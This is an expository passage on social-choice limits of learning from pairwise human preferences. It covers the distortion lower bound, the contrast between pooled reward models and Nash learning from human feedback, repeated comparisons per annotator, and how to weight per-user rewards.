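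*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility such methods can lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. The model assumes that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users have the same rationality coefficient β, so it includes a common unit of utility.

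Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 10 and 40 percent of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from B, so they almost always choose A. The other 60 percent get 0 from A and 0.16 from B, and choose A about one time in six. A wins about half of all comparisons, although its average utility is 0.4 and B's is about 0.1. Swapping A and B gives a population in which B has about four times A's average utility, but the win rate is still about 50 percent. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can tell these populations apart.

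Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

for some population. This is 5 if β is 10, but only 1.08 if β is 1. The bound is lower for noisier choices because, when utility differences are small compared with the noise, the probability of choosing an answer rises almost in a straight line with the difference in utility. Win rates then come close to measuring average utility. Less noisy choices show which answer a user prefers, but not by how much.

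The usual pooled reward does worse than this bound. Without a limit on how far the model can move from its original behaviour, its distortion is at least about β when β is large. With the limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a reward, achieves the best possible guarantee of about β/2. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mix the limit allows.

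Collecting more than one comparison from each annotator can help distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. The win rate is 50 percent if everyone is indifferent between two answers, but also if half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. If annotators see the same pair twice and answer independently each time, the indifferent ones will contradict themselves half the time, while those with strong preferences almost never will. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out how different types of preference are distributed in the population. But the developer has to keep track of which comparisons came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to the pooled reward and to Nash learning when users make several comparisons.

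Two papers from October 2026 take up questions that this work leaves open. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* examines how many comparisons each user must repeat before a developer can rank models by average utility. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* points out that Nash learning's guarantee for a whole population doesn't extend to groups within it, and examines whether one method can give the same guarantee to several overlapping groups.

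A developer who has learned a separate reward for each user still has to combine them. Halpern and colleagues mention multiplying utilities as a way to favour even outcomes. For two users, utilities of 2 and 2 have a product of 4, while 3 and 1 have a product of 3. But comparisons don't reveal anyone's zero point, so the developer could just as well add 10 to the second user's utilities. The products would then be 24 and 33, which reverses the order.

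*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the only way to combine users' rewards that gives the same best policy for every set of rewards consistent with the data is a weighted sum, with or without an added constant. The developer must still choose the weights. If every user's fitted reward gets the same weight, each person's gains are measured in units of the noise in their own choices, so an annotator who chooses carelessly counts for less than a careful one who cares just as much.
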